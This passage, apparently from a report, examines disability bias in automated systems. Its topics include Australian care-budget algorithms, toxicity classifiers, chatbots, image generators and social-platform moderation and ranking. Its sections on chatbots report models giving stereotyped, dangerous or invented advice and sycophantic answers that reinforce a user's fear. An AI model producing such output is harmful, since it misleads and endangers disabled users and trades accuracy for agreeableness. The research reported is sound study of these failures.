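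They also wanted assessors with professional expertise. The Centre for Disability Studies normally requires people it accredits to use I-CAN to have a relevant professional background, such as nursing or allied health, though it considers others case by case. A manager at the staff briefing said this would be desirable but not mandatory for the NDIA's assessors. The formula can't account for anything an untrained assessor misses in the interview.

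The department says the final method will be "independently validated", and the NDIA is running mock assessments with participants to see whether the resulting budgets meet their needs. These tests could answer many of the objections if the agency publishes enough detail. Useful results would include how often two assessors reach different budgets for the same person, and how many people in each disability group get less than they need. Comparing new budgets with old ones would be less informative, since the government considers the old ones inconsistent.

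Van Toorn returned to the subject in December 2025 in UNSW's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*. Robodebt was an unlawful automated scheme that demanded welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of Australians. She accepts that human decisions about disabled people are often biased, but argues that removing discretion makes any flaw in the assessment more serious, because it goes straight into the budget. This argument is stronger than a general objection to algorithms, and it supports keeping a formula for consistency and adding a person who can depart from it.

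### What happened without an override in aged care

Australia's home care system for older people already works without that kind of override. An algorithm in the government's Integrated Assessment Tool classifies each person's needs. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a health department official told senators that the law does not let staff override the classification. Senator David Pocock asked what the human decision-maker was for if they couldn't change it.

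Figures from Aged Care Guide suggest that the classifications are often wrong for people who ask for a review. Reviewers changed 132 decisions, about 59% of those they decided, and upheld 92. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Senators learned that the government had not trialled the algorithm before introducing it.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to introduce a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee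 has since called for a law change that would let assessors override the algorithm.

The aged care tool is different from I-CAN, so its errors don't show that the disability scheme's budgets will be wrong. But under both designs, a person who sees a mistake in the result can't correct it directly. If staff could override results, they might do so more readily for people who are good at complaining, and the old inconsistencies could return. Requiring a written reason for each override and publishing how often staff make them would limit that risk and show which parts of the formula fail most often.

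The August 2026 law requires an independent review of its effects on access, support and appeal rights. The review will begin in October 2027, when the first adults to receive the new budgets will have had them for no more than six months.

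## What language and image models say about disabled people

Language and image models learn patterns from huge collections of text and pictures, including patterns in how people write about disability. A government can publish the table it uses to convert a care assessment into hours of care, but nobody wrote a comparable table for how a chatbot describes a blind teacher or what an image generator draws when asked for a disabled person.

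### How a neutral mention changes a score

A language model stores each word as a long list of numbers. In the first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts a missing or upcoming word, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. If people often mention mental illness when they write about crime, the numbers for "mental illness" come to reflect some of that association.

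Developers build other tools on top of these numbers, such as sentiment analysers, which score how positive a text is, and toxicity classifiers, which estimate how likely a comment is to be abusive. Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled, and the labels add a second source of associations. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) examined a large set of such comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective toxicity classifier. Labellers had marked 21% of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of the whole set. The words "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" also appeared significantly more often in comments that mentioned mental illness.

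Like the French benefits score, a simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence would multiply odds, using one factor per word. The odds are 0.087 at 8% and 0.27 at 21%, so a mention of mental illness gets a factor of about 3. A friendly comment that otherwise had a 5% chance of being toxic would rise to about 14%. Modern classifiers also take context into account, but a short sentence contains little of it. The 21% figure is accurate for the comments as a group, probably because many people use these words as insults, but it is a poor guide to whether a comment is toxic when someone is describing their own life.

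Hutchinson and colleagues, who worked at Google, found this effect in Perspective itself. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, it scored "I am a tall person" at 0.03, "I am a blind person" at 0.39 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62. The average effect was smaller in their main test, which replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that style guides recommend raised the toxicity score by 0.007 on average, and phrases they discourage raised it by 0.057. Some disabilities had a stronger effect than others even with recommended wording.

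In *Automated Ableism*, Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) asked whether the bias came from the tools or from the conversations they score. They collected Reddit and Twitter posts about disability and replaced the words "disability" and "disabled" with other terms. Sentences that mentioned no group scored close to neutral, so the topic wasn't the main cause. The researchers then ran 1,920 test sentences, written from ten templates such as "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden", through six widely used tools. All six showed significant bias.

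The size of the bias depended on the wording. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" and "depression" lowered the score from VADER, a sentiment analyser, by 0.25 on average. Scores from TextBlob, another analyser, didn't change for clinical terms but dropped by 0.21 for everyday ones like "deaf" and "blind". Narayanan Venkit and colleagues attribute the bias to associations learned in training, but that can't fully explain VADER's scores, because VADER uses a fixed word list. "Loss" and "depression" presumably have low scores in that list, which makes sense for rating film reviews but very little sense for describing people.

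Their results for the toxicity classifier Toxic-BERT show that an attempt to reduce bias can improve scores on one test and make them worse on another. One version was trained on data intended to reduce unintended bias. On the social media posts, everyday disability terms received a mean toxicity score of 0.25 from this version and 0.48 from the original. On the template sentences, the same terms raised this version's score by 0.10 and the original's by 0.06.

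### Three faults in generated text

A single score can't capture what is wrong with a whole answer from a chatbot. Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) held focus groups where disabled people discussed what dialogue models write about disability. Participants found the output subtly offensive and reductive, according to the summary in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026). The study's title begins "I wouldn't say offensive but...", and answers can be bad in several ways without being abusive.

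Imagine a blind man who asks a chatbot how to train as a chef.

| Fault | Invented answer | How someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Blind people are a menace in a kitchen and nobody should hire one | A toxicity classifier, or a list of abusive phrases |
| Stereotyped | He might prefer massage or piano tuning | Comparing many answers to blind and sighted people |
| Polite but condescending | His courage is an inspiration, and he should start by learning to make toast | A reader who knows what blind cooks do |

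Patronizing praise and stereotyping overlap, since praising a blind man's courage for wanting a job relies on a stereotype about blindness. It is still useful to separate them because they need different tests. Praise can be sincere, and a stereotyped suggestion might suit a particular person, so a single answer is often ambiguous.

Comparison across many texts reduces the ambiguity. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, have a model write pairs of texts about the same situation, changing only whether the person belongs to a particular group. They then compute a score for each expression:

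score = log (frequency in texts about the group ÷ frequency in the other texts)

If "inspiring" appeared six times as often in stories about disabled workers, its score would be about 1.8. If "reliable" appeared a third as often, its score would be about −1.1. A toxicity filter would flag neither word, and a reader of one story might notice nothing. Together, the scores would show that admiration had replaced ordinary professional praise. Experts then read the passages where high-scoring expressions cluster and judge whether those expressions do harm, because some differences, such as mentions of a white cane, are harmless.

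### What tests of newer chatbots found

In *DisaBench*, Microsoft researchers Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) developed a list of twelve harms with help from workshops involving more than 100 disabled people. They wrote 175 prompts, about half designed to provoke a bad answer, and gave them to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Annotators with experience of disability judged the 525 answers without knowing which model had produced them.

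The judges classed 23.6% of the answers as harmful. Overt abuse was rare, and stereotyping accounted for 42% of the answers that both assigned annotators considered harmful. Ordinary questions with no provocation produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In another, a Deaf user asked about careers and got a list of jobs open to Deaf people. A third user, who felt unsafe leaving the house, asked for everything that could go wrong outside and got a thorough list. That answer is polite and does what the user asked, but it reinforces the user's fear of going out.

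The researchers wrote the questions to probe suspected weaknesses, so the 13.9% isn't the rate in everyday use. Microsoft's own Phi-4 did best, at 16%, against 32% for Llama 4. The researchers sensibly hid the models' names from the annotators, but 175 prompts are too few to rank models in general.

In a larger study, *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They paired each of 234 ordinary questions with nine versions that each mentioned a different type of disability. One question asks how parents can support children's education at home, and a paired version asks the same about children with vision impairments. They counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse.

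The disability version scored worse on tone in 50% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two answers differ somewhat, and the disability version could score worse in up to half the pairs even if disability made no difference. Panda and colleagues also measured tone with VADER, one of the tools that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had found biased. Answers about hearing had the largest drop in tone, possibly because VADER scores the "loss" in "hearing loss" as negative. But VADER's word list can't explain everything, since answers about mental health had the smallest drop.

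The factual mistakes are more convincing evidence of a problem. Models recommended captions and sign language interpreters for people with visual impairments, and a screen reader for people with hearing impairments. One invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. Another language model, whose marks agreed well with human ones, graded the answers and rated the one concerning disability lower in 23% to 57% of pairs. Some of the drop may reflect harder questions, since advice for a blind child is more specialised than advice for children in general, but a parent who relies on that advice still gets a worse answer. Larger models tended to make fewer factual errors, but their tone was no better.

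### The wheelchair as a default

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Captions probably mention disability mostly when it is visible, so a photograph of a deaf woman buying bread is likely to have the caption "woman buying bread". The model then learns the word "disabled" mainly from pictures with obvious equipment. Mack and colleagues (2024) titled their study of image models "They only care to show us the wheelchair". *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which disabled people assessed generated images. The images often portrayed disabled people as sad or lonely wheelchair users, and sometimes made the equipment more visible than the person.

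Recent image models still often depict disabled people with wheelchairs. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026), Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff generated 119,680 images with 17 models, including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, and used software to sort them into ten clusters by appearance. Based on the published cluster sizes, about 73% of the images of a "disabled" person fell into two clusters in which "wheelchair" was among the most common words in automatic descriptions. By comparison, the paper cites figures showing that 12.2% of American adults have a mobility disability of any kind and 13.8% have a cognitive disability.

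The models also tended to depict disabled people as older. Older white women appeared about 11 times as often in images of a "disabled" person as in images with no disability mentioned, and young white women about a third as often. Software that rates how well a picture matches a phrase gave its highest scores to the clusters of images with wheelchairs and blindfolds, so tuning a generator to raise that score would favor these stereotyped images. Adding an activity to the request, such as reading or shopping, made the disabled person look more competent by the study's automatic measure. No disabled people rated the images, so the measure may miss portrayals they would find insulting.

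One picture of a wheelchair user is a good response to a request for a disabled person, because a still picture can't easily show dyslexia and the person asking may want the disability to be recognisable. The problem is when a hundred requests produce little else. A generator could avoid this by varying the signs of disability and sometimes including none.

Attempts to diversify images may have side effects. Tian and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion XL, which has few safeguards, with DALL·E 3, whose developers had tried to diversify its output. Both models' images for "a person with a disability" resembled their images of mobility impairment more than those of blindness or deafness, though the skew was smaller in DALL·E 3. But for depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, human judges picked DALL·E 3's pictures, which often showed isolated figures in dark rooms, as the more negative in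 66 of 93 comparisons. An automatic analysis gave the opposite result, apparently because it relied on faces and missed the setting.

Only three people judged the pairs. The researchers did not select them for experience of disability, and only one showed a clear preference individually. The two models also differ in many ways besides their safeguards. The comparison is a reason to test portrayals of mental illness separately after any repair, but it can't establish that the safeguards caused the gloom.

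### Asking a model what is ableist

People also use language models to judge text, including in moderation, where a wrong judgement can hide a disabled person's post. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) gathered 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones, mostly from social media. They then collected ratings of the comments from 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people, four language models and three toxicity classifiers. The figures below are average ratings out of 10.

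| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Toxicity classifiers | 3.3–4.0 | – | – |

The classifiers missed most of the harm, and the language models came much closer to disabled people's ratings. The language models' largest errors concerned compliments. Disabled raters scored a remark that autism is a gift that "makes you smart" at 9.7 for toxicity, while GPT-4 scored it at 3.8. The models also rated some comments too harshly. Claude scored a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur at 6.6 for ableism, while disabled people scored it at 1.3. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues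 (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, found a similar weakness in how four language models judged comments about autistic people. The models recognised the vocabulary but often missed the offence, because they relied on keywords while human annotators considered the speaker and the context.

Phutane and colleagues then showed 40 more disabled people the models' explanations. Many found them generic and clinical, and one called them "condemnation with no explanation". Gemini described a comment praying for God to take someone's wheelchair away as extremely malicious, but a disabled participant thought the writer probably didn't realise that some people need a wheelchair permanently.

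A later study was more favourable. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to mark and correct ableist wording in short stories, and combined their notes into one set per story. GPT-4o annotated the same stories. More than 100 other disabled people then reviewed both sets, believing that software had written both. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time, but 44% preferred the GPT-4o version overall and 23% the human one. Reviewers liked the GPT-4o version's clear and consistent style.

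The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers had told the human annotators to write like a spell checker and avoid personal anecdotes, which removed much of what participants in the other study valued in human explanations. GPT-4o also drafted the summaries of the human notes, and the researchers edited those drafts. The result is good evidence that a model can help a writer revise a draft, but much weaker evidence that disabled people prefer to hear about ableism from a model.

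### When disabled people disagree

In one of that study's stories, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of participants considered the sentence ableist because it treats making coffee as a triumph. The other participants' view is also reasonable, since someone who has recently lost their sight might feel that way.

Disagreement of this kind is common. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Among Smith and colleagues' annotators, kappa ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about learning disabilities. In DisaBench, it was 0.09 for pity. Asking only people with the relevant disability doesn't solve the problem, since Smith and colleagues' annotators all had it. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half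 the raters give a sentence 2 and half give it 8, the mean is 5, which nobody chose.

A model should still directly correct false claims, such as the claim that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. It also has little reason to be vague about stereotyping and physical danger, where DisaBench's annotators agreed most. Many disabled participants disliked Llama's hedging when it called plainly condescending comments "potentially condescending".

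For a sentence like the one about Emily, the model would do better to explain the objection, mention that disabled people differ, offer one or two alternatives and leave the choice to the writer. Smith and colleagues' participants asked for several of these things. Strong hedging is accurate here because opinion is divided. Kim and colleagues point out that "handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive to many English speakers, so the answer may also depend on where the writer lives.

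Automated editing needs the most restraint when disabled people are describing themselves. One Deaf participant objected that GPT-4o's corrections had removed mentions of Deafness and weakened the portrayal of the character. A writing tool that replaces a disabled author's words with approved ones comes close to epistemic injustice, and it would do so in the same way for everyone who uses it.

### Whether later training has removed the worst output

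Developers can reply that much of this evidence concerns old tools. After initial training, they train chatbots further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences, and many add filters that block offensive requests. The reply is largely right about hostile text. Kim and colleagues found little overt abuse even though about half their prompts were designed to provoke harm, and the tools Hutchinson and colleagues tested had no comparable further training. More capable models are also likely to make fewer factual mistakes, such as recommending a screen reader to a Deaf student. The newest chatbots in these studies date from spring 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

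The reply is less convincing about stereotypes and condescension, because later training can replace insults with excessive praise. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compares Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that language models generated in their voices, and warns that idealised portraits, like negative ones, can harm people. A user who asks for a realistic character with chronic pain may get one who quickly overcomes it. Training on people's preferences can also reward agreeable answers over accurate ones, which may be why a frightened user gets a list of everything that could go wrong outdoors.

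The usual measures would miss these faults. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 1% of the answers that DisaBench's annotators considered harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. A company relying on these tools could reasonably conclude that its model had almost no problem with disability. Other benchmarks may have similar gaps. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues argue in *Common Sense or Ableism?* (2026) that what counts as common sense in standard tests might not apply to disabled people, so a model could lose marks for an answer that suits them.

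Kim and colleagues did not release an automatic judge with their prompts because they think people with relevant experience need to read the answers. Their own procedure supports this, since the fifth rater, who settled disputed cases and had experience of testing AI for faults but not of disability, flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own disability matched the harm. Human review is slow and expensive, but with only 175 prompts, a company could pay disabled reviewers to check every major release.

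## Visibility on social platforms

Many disabled people post videos about their own lives on YouTube, TikTok and similar platforms, which lets them portray themselves instead of leaving it to film-makers or chatbots. Some earn money from these videos. The platforms' rules, moderators and software help determine how many people see each post.

### Three decisions about one video

A creator's reach depends on three kinds of decision by the platform. Moderation decisions determine whether a post may stay online. Ranking decisions determine who is shown the post, for example in TikTok's For You feed, the recommended videos that users see when they open the app. Advertising decisions determine whether a business may pay to promote a post and whether the platform will run advertisements with a video, which is how many creators earn money.

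Imagine a woman who films herself swimming with a new prosthetic leg. An assumption about disability could affect each decision.

| Decision | What the platform checks | Possible assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Whether the video breaks a rule, such as a ban on sexual images | An unusual body in a swimsuit is indecent | The platform removes the video |
| Ranking | How likely each user is to click and keep watching | Only people who already watch disability videos will be interested | Few strangers see it |
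| Advertising | Whether the product or subject is allowed | Anything with a prosthesis in it is medical | The platform rejects the advertisement |

The woman will probably find out if the platform removes her video or rejects an advertisement, but if the ranking algorithm shows the video to fewer people, her only evidence is a low view count.

### TikTok's rule for vulnerable users

TikTok once deliberately limited disabled people's reach. Köver and Reuter (2019), in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, describe internal rules obtained by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The rules required moderators to treat videos by users "susceptible to harassment or cyberbullying based on their physical or mental condition" as a risk, whatever the content.

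TikTok moderators marked disabled people's videos "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country of upload. A German creator could then reach at most 5.5 million users instead of about a billion. Videos by people the rules considered especially vulnerable, such as those with autism, Down syndrome or facial disfigurement, could also be marked "Auto R". This kept them out of the For You feed once they passed a certain number of views. Moderators had about half a minute to judge a video, and some videos lasted only 15 seconds. They could only look for visible signs of disability, and autism often has none.

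TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos it capped automatically. Some posted about disability, while others were fat or openly gay. One was Annika, a 21-year-old who posted dance videos. After two went viral, she gained thousands of followers and was abused for two or three months, including in a message telling her to kill herself. She said her new audience had made her stronger. She learned about the list only from the journalists.

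TikTok said it had chosen the rules early on to counter bullying, had meant them to be temporary and had realised that the approach was wrong. Law Street Media's *TikTok Accused of Discrimination Against Persons With Disabilities* quotes a statement that the company had "long since changed the earlier policy". But the leaked documents show that the rules were in force until at least September 2019, at most a few months before the story appeared. According to a source at TikTok, staff had repeatedly objected to the rules, but decision-makers in China had dismissed their concerns.

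This assumption came from a rule that people wrote, not from training data. The rule used disability as a proxy for being bullied and for being unable to cope with bullying.

### Removed posts and rejected advertisements

A rule that doesn't mention disability can also be wrongly applied to disabled users. *Sparkling Silence* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 15 Deaf or hard-of-hearing livestreamers in China. One of them, a sign language teacher, raised her middle finger on camera because she was signing the words "middle finger", and the platform immediately banned her livestream. Another streamer said that obscene signing in some Deaf livestreams goes unnoticed because the platforms have no moderators who know sign language. Not having such moderators can therefore lead to wrongful bans as well as missed abuse. Only one streamer described such a ban in detail, so we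 can't tell from the interviews how common these bans are, or whether software or a person made the mistake.

*Vulnerable, Victimized, and Objectified* (Heung, Jiang et al., 2024) surveyed 50 disabled creators and interviewed 20 of them. One woman said TikTok had removed a video of her trying on swimsuits, although she could find 50 similar videos by women with more typical bodies. Facebook removed another woman's swimsuit photo after someone reported it. Moderators may never have looked at similar photos that stayed up, so the bias could come from the users who report posts as well as from the platform.

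The woman with the swimsuit video has dwarfism, and her height became a proxy for her age. Large numbers of harassers reported her as underage, and TikTok stopped her from livestreaming. She sent the company identity documents proving her age several times, but it didn't restore livestreaming until almost two years later, after a relative contacted an employee.

Advertising systems have made similar mistakes with products. In early 2021, according to The New York Times' *Why Is Facebook Rejecting These Fashion Ads?*, Facebook's automated system rejected an advertisement for a grey hoodie that read "I am immunocompromised — Please give me space", treating it as a medical product. MediaPost's *Facebook Algo Rejecting Clothing Ads Made For People With Disabilities* reports that at least six other small companies had similar problems. One had hundreds of products rejected, and the companies had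 to appeal item by item.

Lucy Jones, whose company FFORA makes bags and accessories that attach to wheelchairs, told FashionUnited that these products were no more medical than a bicycle cup holder. She changed the wording of her advertisements and eventually stopped running them, which greatly reduced the company's audience. Restricting medical advertising can protect people from quack cures, and a wheelchair in an advertisement probably indicates a medical product most of the time, but not when a company sells ordinary things to wheelchair users. These reports are more than five years old, so they can't show how well the current system works.

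YouTube can also withdraw advertising from a creator's video, which creators call demonetisation. *It's not wrong, but I'm quite disappointed* (Choi, Lee and Hong, 2022) is based on interviews with eight disabled YouTubers in South Korea. One blind creator regained advertising on a video after she replaced the word "blindness" in its title. This is better evidence than a fall in views that the wording mattered, because she changed one word and the decision changed. It also fits the finding that toxicity classifiers score neutral mentions of disability as more abusive. It isn't proof, since a second check of the original title might also have restored the advertising.

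### What the ranking rewards

*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), a law article, lists click-through rate and average viewing time among the factors that determine a video's visibility on YouTube. A simple ranking could combine them:

expected viewing time = chance of a click × minutes watched

The invented figures below compare a prank on a blind man with a wheelchair user's test of the local buses.

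| Video | General audience | People interested in disability |
|---|---|---|
| Prank on a blind man | 10% × 4 minutes = 0.40 | 5% × 1 minute = 0.05 |
| Test of the local buses | 2% × 3 minutes = 0.06 | 20% × 6 minutes = 1.20 |

This ranking would show the prank to the general public and the bus test to people who already care about the subject, even though it doesn't penalise disability.

The Korean creators described both effects. One was upset by the popularity of "social experiment" videos, such as one with 31 million views that tests whether passers-by will steal money from a blind man. Two others tried provocative titles, including "Tic Disorder, Ready to Die". These videos did well, but worried viewers were angry, and one of the two felt he was contradicting his own message that he could live independently. Both creators eventually tried to ignore their view counts.

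Videos explaining disability mostly reached people who had searched for the subject or just watched something similar. One creator compared this to "a stagnant lake". She had hoped her video about massage parlours run by blind people would inform the public, but it mostly reached blind people and people in the trade.

Deaf creators face a related choice between Deaf and hearing audiences. Some streamers in *Sparkling Silence* found that writing on a pad attracted hearing viewers, who brought in more money, but drove Deaf viewers away. A researcher who interviewed 15 Deaf creators on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, in 2023 and 2024 reported in Sixth Tone that their audiences' tastes almost always pushed them to reframe their subjects for hearing users.

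Platforms choose to measure what viewers want by clicks and minutes watched, and a video can get plenty of both by humiliating someone. Platforms would therefore be only partly right to reply that they just give viewers what they want.

### How creators test a ranking they can't see

Creators form theories about how platforms rank content from their own results. A Korean wheelchair user changed the title "Virtual Housewarming Party with a Wheelchair" to "Virtual Housewarming Party" and added "Customized for Wheelchairs", so that people looking for room tours would find it. Another talked about disability while trying on new make-up, and the four search terms that brought in most of her viewers were all names of beauty products.

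A third, who has low vision, ran what he called a test channel. For several months he posted only about disability, and in another trial he deleted every word related to disability from his titles. He tracked his views and subscribers throughout and concluded, "I don't know what the algorithm is anymore." With only one channel, he couldn't separate the effect of a title from the effects of the season, the subject or a competitor's new video.

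None of the eight thought YouTube's ranking discriminated against disability. Their figures seem to support this, since videos about disability averaged more views than other videos on eight of their nine channels. But one of those channels had only one video on any other subject, and a few hits probably raised the average a lot on the two largest.

Other creators suspect a shadow ban, in which a platform reduces someone's visibility without telling them. Two of the Deaf streamers in China had stopped getting new viewers from the home page. One asked every Deaf streamer she knew, and all of them said the same. She thought hostile users might have reported them, or that the platform had cut traffic to disabled people because more people were pretending to be deaf. Cao and colleagues couldn't verify either explanation.

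Reports like these are good evidence of removals, bans and rejected advertisements, which creators observe directly, but weak evidence of why a post got few views. They can also miss suppression, as the people whose reach TikTok limited in 2019 apparently didn't know about it. Creators' beliefs about whether a ranking is fair are therefore inconclusive either way.

### What audits and platform data add

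In an audit, people outside the company compare many accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. They found a gap between opposing sides too large for chance to plausibly explain when they pooled all the hourly figures, but the gap disappeared when they gave each account one value.

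The pooled test was misleading because a video's view count barely changes from one hour to the next, so the half a million records contained far less information than the same number of independent records would. When the researchers randomly assigned political sides to accounts, the pooled test still found a difference 95% of the time, while the account-level test did so about 4% of the time. The accounts on each side also differed in size and language. On the Israel–Palestine topic, the typical pro-Palestinian account was 3.6 times as large as the typical pro-Israeli one, and larger accounts tend to get fewer views per follower.

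The audit could rule out only fairly large differences, and it didn't study disability. Its method is still useful for disabled creators, who would need to be compared with accounts of similar size, language and subject, using a test designed for the kind of limit they suspect. Ibrahim and Girmay represented each account by its median video, which could miss a cap like TikTok's "Auto R" because that cap affected only videos that were doing well. If a platform stopped recommending certain people's videos at 10,000 views, their typical video might look normal, but many of their hits would stall soon after 10,000 and very few would reach 100,000, a pattern an auditor could look for.

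View counts don't show whether a video got few views because the platform showed it to few people or because viewers weren't interested. The platform's records could answer this, because they should show whether the video was restricted and how many people's feeds included it. A platform could also test the effect of a disability term by showing randomly chosen users the same video with or without the term in its title. In the TikTok case, the decisive evidence was a leaked document.

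### Harassment and personal filters

The bullying TikTok gave as its reason is real. In the 2024 survey by Heung and colleagues, 96% of creators reported hate or harassment because of their disability. The researchers identified 11 types, including death threats, sexual harassment and accusations of faking a disability. They recruited people who had disclosed a disability publicly, so the figure doesn't apply to all disabled users. Platforms rarely acted when creators reported the abuse. Some creators responded by making their accounts private or closing the comments. One turned down contracts worth thousands of dollars because harassers accused her of faking autism for money.

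Personal moderation tools, which are filters that users set for themselves, are one alternative. In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed designs for such tools to 23 disabled social media users. Most of them preferred switches for particular types of ableist comment to a scale from mild to severe. One man found patronising comments more draining than open hate because he felt he had to educate the people who wrote them. A filter that removed only the comments rated most severe would have left the patronising ones in place.

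Most participants also liked content warnings, which let them decide whether to read a comment, but disliked having AI rewrite comments politely. One called the rewritten version "diet ableism". They worried that a filter would hide friends who call themselves "cripple", and some wanted to exempt particular accounts or undo the filter's mistakes. A filter can also hide a threat that someone needs to know about. Several objected that other users would still see the abuse, so they wanted platforms to act on it as well.

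### Whether hiding people can be justified

The best case for TikTok's rule is that fewer viewers mean fewer abusers. If one viewer in 1,000 leaves an abusive comment, a video with 100,000 viewers attracts 100 such comments, and a cap of 10,000 viewers cuts them to 10. A filter that catches 80% of the original 100 leaves 20, so the cap protects the creator better. But the cap also removes 90% of the audience, which may include other disabled people looking for advice and the strangers whose views the creator hoped to change.

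Some creators would accept that trade, and those who make their accounts private already do. TikTok made the choice for creators without telling them. Constantin Grosch of the German disability organisation AbilityWatch argued that measures against bullying should restrict what bullies do rather than restrict their victims. Protecting disabled people as a group also requires the platform to work out who is disabled, which raises the same dilemma of visibility as biometric systems.

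Children are a harder case, because a 13-year-old, with or without Down syndrome, may not foresee what happens when a video goes viral. A platform could limit the reach of all young users by default and let parents help decide when to lift the limit. During a coordinated attack on an adult, it could reasonably restrict a video for a few hours without asking the creator first, as long as it told them at once and let them reverse the decision, which Annika would probably have done.

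## How disabled people use and work around automated systems

Creators commonly reword titles to suit ranking algorithms. Disabled people also adapt chatbots, image describers and captioning software to their own needs, such as working out what a manager's vague email means. Jang and colleagues' 2026 review describes a paradox in which these aids remove barriers but can also strengthen the norms that created those barriers.

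### Writing assistants and masking

Masking means hiding or suppressing disabled traits to pass as non-disabled. An autistic worker might force eye contact in meetings or add pleasantries to a blunt email. *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* (Glazko, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that masking can help people avoid discrimination but is also linked to exhaustion, loss of identity and suicidality.

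Eight neurodivergent authors studied their own use of generative AI, which they said was often a means of survival. Between March and July 2024, each kept a diary for a month by talking to a custom chatbot, and another chatbot then interviewed them. They collected 67 reflections and merged them into composite characters so that readers couldn't identify any one author's condition.

Isaiah, a composite with social anxiety who speaks English as a second language, put off emailing a professor until a chatbot helped with the wording. The draft sounded professional but "definitely took away my entire voice", so Isaiah had to revise it many times. Another composite, Sam, expected a doctor to dismiss their symptoms, so they rehearsed the appointment with a chatbot and learned the medical terms. The doctor took Sam seriously and arranged treatment.

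The team tagged 41 experiences in the diary passages as good, 22 as bad and 14 as mixed. They tagged an inauthentic voice 14 times and an output error only six times. The loss of voice mainly affected authors who weren't white, while two white authors described learning from AI, in one case how to write more clearly. Because the group had only eight people, this difference is only a reason for further research.

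All eight live in the United States, studied computing and had used AI regularly for at least three months. The team wanted successful early adopters, so the study leaves out people who tried AI and gave up, and provides little evidence about people with less technical confidence. Microsoft and GitHub, which sell AI tools, paid for part of the work, though its conclusions do little to promote such products.

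Studies of social media cover many more people in less depth, but they leave out people who don't post. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) analyses 3,984 posts about autistic users' experiences with ChatGPT. These users gave it planning tasks and used it to manage their emotions, find support for their autistic identity and translate between neurodivergent and neurotypical ways of communicating. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2024) found that Reddit users modified their prompts to get answers better suited to neurodivergent people.

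An autistic employee can use the same chatbot for translation and for masking. If she asks it what her manager means by "when you get a chance," she learns something about her manager without having to change. Having it make her reply sound more enthusiastic is masking, and her manager learns nothing about how she communicates.

Before leading the 2026 review, JiWoong Jang worked with Moharana and other colleagues on *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024), in which 11 autistic workers asked two apparent chatbots about their own problems at work. One was GPT-4, and the other was a graduate student pretending to be a chatbot. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4, which scored 5.75 out of 7 for helpfulness, compared with 4.2 for the student. For the last five participants, the researchers matched GPT-4's replies to the student's in length and speed, and the gap was larger.

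A counsellor who coaches neurodivergent job-seekers then read the conversations. She thought much of GPT-4's advice resembled her own, but found it often misleading for autistic people. For example, GPT-4 told one user to be approachable, but didn't explain what that involves. It also tended to assume that difficult meetings would go well, which could leave someone unprepared if a supervisor refused an accommodation.

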